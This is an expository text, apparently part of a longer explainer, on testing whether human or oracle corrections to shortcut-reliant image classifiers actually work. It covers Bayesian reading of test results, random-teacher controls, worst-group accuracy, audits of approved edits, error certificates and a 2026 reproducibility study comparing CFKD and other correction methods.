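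The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The tweets had expert answers, and most suggestions matched them. The themes were open to interpretation, so workers had less reason to reject a plausible label. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* shows the influence of AI answers more directly. People decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their minds on 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% when it agreed.

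A feedback loop can hide a model's mistakes even if the teacher never gives a wrong label. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) simulates a system that shows people items it predicts they will find relevant, then learns from their replies. In the basic model, the chance of showing an item is proportional to its predicted probability of relevance. Suppose the birdwatcher's tool chooses probable water birds to show her this way, and gives a duck on a pond a probability of 0.9 and a duck on a lawn 0.1. It will show her the pond duck nine times as often as the lawn duck. If retraining changes these probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, it will show her the pond duck 49 times as often.

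The tool therefore gives her fewer and fewer chances to notice the water birds it misses. Sun and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. In one simulation, a user labelled every item in an artificial dataset correctly. After 200 rounds, the system still wrongly predicted that 4% of the relevant items were irrelevant. In a simulation based on one person's film ratings, the figure was 75%. Showing items at random largely avoided the problem.

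### What a passed test is worth

A developer who has made a correction usually expects it to work, and a passed test feels like confirmation. How much it should add to her confidence depends on how likely the test was to pass if she was wrong. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if right / chance of a pass if wrong)

Suppose a teacher is 90% sure that her assumption is right, which is odds of 9 to 1. If her test passes 90% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising them to 40.5 to 1, or about 98%. A failure has a 10% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if she is wrong, so it divides the original odds by eight, lowering them to 1.125 to 1, or about 53%.

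| Chance of a pass if she is right | Chance of a pass if she is wrong | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 91% | 82% |
| 90% | 20% | 98% | 53% |

The test in the top row passes equally often either way, so she learns nothing from it, even if she repeats it many times. The birdwatcher would be running this kind of test if she checked the model on her matching photographs.

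The mistake in the middle row is more likely. A developer may believe she has the test in the bottom row when her own assumption has also shaped the test labels. A wrong correction might then pass 80% of the time instead of 20%, and she would report 98% confidence when the result justified only 91%. Similarly, GPT-4's score rose because the people supplying the answers had seen its suggestions.

A developer who was confident in her correction will still think it slightly more likely than not to be right after it fails a good test, so she may be tempted to blame the test. A second, independent failure would lower her confidence to about 12%. Rerunning the test on the same photographs wouldn't count as independent, because any problem with them would affect both results.

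The calculation also requires a correction that can be right or wrong, such as "Asthma patients survive because they receive more care." A rule like "Clothing shouldn't count" can be judged right or wrong only after someone specifies a use for the model and a result that would make the rule a bad one.

### Precautions and their limits

A teacher can make her assumptions easier to challenge by writing each one down before testing, along with the intended use and the result that would change her mind. She still needs evidence to test them. For the asthma explanation, that evidence might come from comparing patients with asthma who went to intensive care with those who didn't, although this comparison could mislead because doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care.

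The teacher can hide the model's suggestions for a random share of the labelling, as both suggestion studies did for their control groups. This shows the suggestions' influence, but unaided labels aren't a perfect standard. The crowdworkers often disagreed about the themes, so GPT-4's low score against their unaided labels may partly reflect noise in those labels or a different reading of the themes.

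The teacher can also review random items alongside those the model selects, but rare cases remain hard to find. If one photograph in 100 shows a duck on a lawn, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If she believes that the pond matters for identifying a duck, she may mislabel the duck on the lawn even when she sees it.

Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. This exposes annotators' personal habits, but not assumptions that both groups share. For example, if the instructions for both groups offer only "male" and "female", the new annotators will produce the same two categories.

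To address choices of categories and judgements about what should count, Bell and Wang point to a proposal that people with different interests, including developers and users, should define the tests. A patient, a doctor and an insurer would probably ask different things of the pneumonia model. If they continue to disagree, someone has to decide whose use comes first or maintain separate models. In the gender study, a wider group might have kept the unclear photographs and marked clothing as irrelevant. Hairstyles and make-up would still be inside the outline, and the group would have to decide whether they should count.

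## Testing whether a correction worked

A birdwatcher who has corrected her model for relying on the background needs a test that the model would fail if it still did. She can set one up in five steps:

1. Before correcting anything, she writes down the groups she will test, such as each kind of bird on each background. If she chose them afterwards, she could pick the ones that had improved.
2. She sets aside photographs that break the association, such as ducks on lawns. She doesn't use them to train the model or to choose between versions of it.
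3. She compares the corrected model with the uncorrected one, and with a model corrected by a "random teacher", a program that keeps or discards edits by chance.
4. She reports the accuracy of every group, including any that got worse.
5. She asks someone else to decide what the right answers are and to label the test photographs.

The second step can require many photographs. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and each further shortcut doubles the number, so four shortcuts, counting the background, make 32. A hundred photographs per group are enough to measure an accuracy near 50% to within about ten percentage points, but 32 groups would need 3,200 photographs, many showing rare combinations.

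The fifth step matters because you can't tell from the photographs which feature should determine the label. Suppose the model classifies by the bird in 94 of 100 photographs where bird and background disagree. Its score is 94% if the bird determines the label, but 6% if the background does. Alavi proves that, with one core feature and one shortcut, the two scores add up to 100% for any classifier. If the birdwatcher labels the test photographs and is wrong about which feature should determine the label, a high score shows only that the model has learned her rule.

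### Comparing with the right controls

Most corrections add training examples or training time, which might improve a model regardless of what the teacher decides. Bender and colleagues ruled this out for CFKD, in which a teacher judges altered images, by testing a teacher that judged at random. Accuracy fell to chance.

Outperforming a random teacher is weak evidence that a correction worked, because a random teacher lets through wrong labels that damage the model. A teacher with a consistent misconception might easily outperform a random one and still teach the wrong rule.

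A stricter control picks edits at random from the same library of sensible edits that the full method uses. When Alavi did this on the watermarked bird photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 76.3%, compared with 98.2% when the method selected the edits. Random edits therefore achieved almost a third of the full method's improvement.

Tests that change a suspected feature need a control too. After her correction, the birdwatcher might swap the backgrounds to see whether the model's scores still change, but any large edit changes them somewhat. Alavi first compared such edits with slight changes in brightness and sharpness. By that standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one lake with another, falsely indicated a shortcut, as did 9 of 28 repeat tests on shortcuts the model had already learned to ignore. When Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison instead, both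 kinds of false alarm disappeared, and the test still confirmed every shortcut it had found in the first round. Alavi adopted this comparison only after seeing the original results, so it needs a new trial.

### Averages and worst groups

Ordinary average accuracy is worth reporting because a correction may lower it, but it can stay high while a model relies on a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on small datasets in which the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of pictures. The validation pictures had the same flaw. These are the scores before any correction:

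| Task | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond hair | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

The cancer classifier had the highest validation accuracy of the four, but its accuracy on one test group was below 10%.

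Average group accuracy gives every group equal weight, so common cases don't dominate it, but a gain in one group can still offset a loss in another. In a second version of the cancer task, CFKD left the average at 75.4% while worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. RR-ClArC, another correction method, produced almost the same average, 75.1%, but raised worst-group accuracy to 54.9%.

Worst-group accuracy would show this difference, but it often depends on very few pictures. The smallest test group for blond hair had only 165 pictures. One method lowered accuracy on that group from 38.2% to 35.8%, a difference of four pictures.

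A worst-group score also covers only the groups that somebody defined. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to cluster heatmaps, it grouped some tissue slides by a black bar that happened to appear only on healthy tissue, and it grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. They had no labels for either feature, so they couldn't measure accuracy in those groups. A model could have a high worst-group score across groups defined by hospital and cancer while still relying on the black bar.

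### Measures that reuse the teacher's judgement

Overlap between an explanation and a mask shows whether the highlighted region is the one the teacher wanted. Satriani and colleagues used the same outlines for correction and scoring in the gender study, and the run with the best overlap was less accurate than the uncorrected model. In that run, 58% of the total highlighting still fell on the background, so how successful the correction looks depends on the overlap measure.

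If the birdwatcher wrongly outlines the pond as the relevant region, a model that learns to use the pond will get a better overlap score. A second person's outlines could expose her mistake, but they wouldn't show how the model behaves when the pond changes.

A good-looking map may not help people judge a model either. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports an experiment with a model that answers questions about pictures. Participants' predictions of whether the model would be right were accurate 56.87% of the time with the maps and 57.18% of the time without them.

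Feedback accuracy, which Bender and colleagues proposed for CFKD, has a similar weakness. Software alters validation images until the model changes its answer, and the teacher judges whether the core feature really changed:

feedback accuracy = alterations the teacher accepts as real changes / all alterations

Suppose 30 of 100 alterations turn a duck into a pheasant and the other 70 only replace a pond with grass. A teacher who knows that the label depends on the bird accepts the 30 that change the bird, so feedback accuracy is 30%. If it rises to 80% after retraining, the model is probably relying more on the bird. This measure requires no group labels, and it can reveal a shortcut even when every validation picture contains the usual association.

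But a teacher who believes that the pond matters will accept the 70 pond edits as real changes. As the model comes to rely entirely on the background, her feedback accuracy will approach 100%, while the model's accuracy on ducks on lawns falls to zero. Feedback accuracy measures agreement between the model and the teacher, so it can't reveal an error they share.

### Auditing the approvals

The birdwatcher can ask a second expert to check a random sample of the edits she approved. If a share e of all her approvals is wrong, the chance that 50 random checks find no mistake is (1 − e)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when

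e = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So 50 clean checks give a 95% upper bound of about 5.8% on her error rate. That narrowly misses the 5.6% tolerance for false accepts calculated earlier for a core feature with a reliability of 0.95 and one uncorrected shortcut of 0.90. Getting below it takes 53 clean checks:

| Approvals checked | Mistakes found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
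| 53 | 0 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 84 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The teacher should fix the number of checks in advance. If she plans 53, finds a mistake and continues to 84, she has given herself two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A good teacher can also fail a small audit. Someone who is wrong only 1% of the time has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in 53 checks.

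The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every mistake. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound after 50 clean checks is 11.6%. An auditor who shares the birdwatcher's misconception might not notice any.

Alavi's PEEL method includes an audit of this kind. On the watermarked birds, the audit showed that all 50 sampled edits of one type had replaced the bird itself, so the method discarded that type. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6% on the watermarked birds and from 71.3% to 60.8% on the cats and dogs.

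Those audits had perfect information because a program had assembled the pictures from known parts. Other tests used a second AI model as the auditor and got worse results. In a trial of one image editor on pictures of cars, a first model approved 43 edits. Known outlines showed that 35 of these had altered the car, but the second model flagged only seven. Some of the 35 may not have been false accepts, since an altered car can still be the right type of car. Alavi then changed the auditing rule, and the new rule flagged about half of such edits across three datasets.

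### What an audited certificate covers

An audit measures the teacher's errors, but the birdwatcher also wants to know how often the corrected model will be wrong. Alavi combines the two in a certificate, an upper limit on the model's error rate that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

If an edit leaves the right answer unchanged, the model can be wrong on the edited photograph only if it was already wrong on the original or if the edit changed its answer. Leaving aside sampling error, this gives

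error on validly edited photographs ≤ error on ordinary photographs + c / (1 − δ)

where c is the share of approved edits that change the model's answer and δ is the audit's upper bound on false accepts. Dividing by 1 − δ allows for the possibility that the false accepts made the model look steadier than it is. If there are several types of edit, the certificate uses the type with the largest second term.

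Suppose the model is wrong on 3% of 1,000 fresh photographs. The birdwatcher has two types of edit, tests 1,000 approved edits of each, and finds that at most 2% change the model's answer. An auditor checks 50 more of each type and finds no mistakes. The certificate makes several claims at once, so each needs more than 95% confidence, and the bound on false accepts rises from 5.8% to 9.1%. Sampling margins add 4.5 points to the first error rate and 4.9 to the second:

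3% + 4.5% + (2% + 4.9%) / (1 − 0.091) ≈ 15.1%

The measured rates alone would give about 5%, so most of the limit comes from uncertainty. In Alavi's tests on the birds, the certificates held in all 20 cases but were similarly loose, with limits of 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

The certificate doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits change. If nobody edited the photographer's signature, for example, the model may still depend on it. The certificate also doesn't cover two edits combined, such as a new background and a new watermark in the same photograph. It gives no limit on errors in the group where a shortcut is reversed, because an average over all the edited photographs can hide errors concentrated in that group.

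The certificate also assumes that the choice of which edits to approve doesn't depend on the content of the photographs. In an extreme case, a teacher might approve edits only to photographs that the model already gets wrong. If those edits never changed the model's answers, it would be wrong on every approved edit, but the certificate would show an error rate little higher than the model's ordinary one. Finally, the photographs and the audit must be new, meaning that neither was used to choose the model or the edits.

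### The 2026 reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under conditions meant to resemble medical research, with little data and a very strong shortcut. Besides CFKD, RR-ClArC and Group DRO, they tested DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers from each group, and P-ClArC, which removes a known spurious feature from the network's internal representation.

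The experiments used the same five tasks as the original CFKD experiments. Four of the tasks had two versions, each with 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation. The symmetric version had two rare groups and the asymmetric version had one. Each rare group had eight training pictures and only two validation pictures. The fifth task, which used follicle images, kept its original proportions, for nine datasets in all.

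CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine and came second on two. These are the results for the asymmetric versions, with true group labels for the methods that need them. Average group accuracy comes first in each cell, followed by worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.1% / 12.0% | 59.4% / 1.0% | 76.2% / 40.6% | 75.4% / 42.1% |
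| DFR | 73.9% / 50.0% | 58.2% / 1.5% | 76.9% / 41.8% | 81.8% / 60.5% |
| Group DRO | 77.1% / 58.8% | 64.0% / 42.7% | 77.2% / 43.0% | 81.0% / 75.6% |
| P-ClArC | 85.2% / 63.0% | 65.6% / 14.3% | 77.1% / 55.8% | 81.5% / 65.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 92.4% / 81.0% | 80.5% / 65.4% | 78.6% / 66.1% | 75.1% / 54.9% |
| CFKD | 91.5% / 78.0% | 86.6% / 84.4% | 87.2% / 67.9% | 75.4% / 36.2% |

Group DRO and P-ClArC gained less than CFKD on most datasets, but they raised the average on all nine. The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage, because DFR works best with pictures the network hasn't seen and here it had to reuse training pictures. The network already classified most of those correctly, so retraining had few errors to fix.

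The shortage of labelled exceptions also made it hard to choose between versions of a corrected model. A model that gets half of a rare group right has a 25% chance of classifying both validation pictures correctly. Among 20 such models with independent results, at least one would almost certainly look perfect. For blond hair, P-ClArC did better on the validation pictures when applied at an early layer of the network, although a later layer did better on the test pictures. The problem was worst for methods with many settings, because they offered more chances to pick a version that had done well by luck.

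Real projects rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, mostly by drawing the clusters by hand, and they already knew which shortcut to look for. In one rare group of the smiling portraits, only 20% of the labels were right. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 57.0% on that dataset instead of 68.7%. Another version they had trained would have done about as well as before, but they couldn't identify it because the validation pictures were mislabelled.

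CFKD has the advantage of needing no group labels, but the study isn't independent evidence for it. Both researchers helped develop the method, and CFKD's scores on the five datasets shared with the original paper are identical to the published ones. But the baseline for follicles rose from 65.9% to 72.5%, which cuts CFKD's gain there from 18 points to about 11.

CFKD's teacher in this study was again an oracle. The researchers had planted or strengthened the shortcut in eight of the nine datasets, and only the follicle-size shortcut was natural. Most other tests of corrections use similar substitutes for human teachers or natural shortcuts, including the gender study, Alavi's audits and nearly all of the original CFKD experiments. People supplied the corrections in the tests of Clarify, FIND and CBDebug, but usually for shortcuts that researchers already knew about.

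When a correction fails, it can also be hard to tell whether the oracle's judgments were the cause. When CFKD failed on the asymmetric tissue slides, Delzer and Bender looked through the altered images and found them plausible, but they couldn't tell whether the oracle had judged them correctly without a pathologist.
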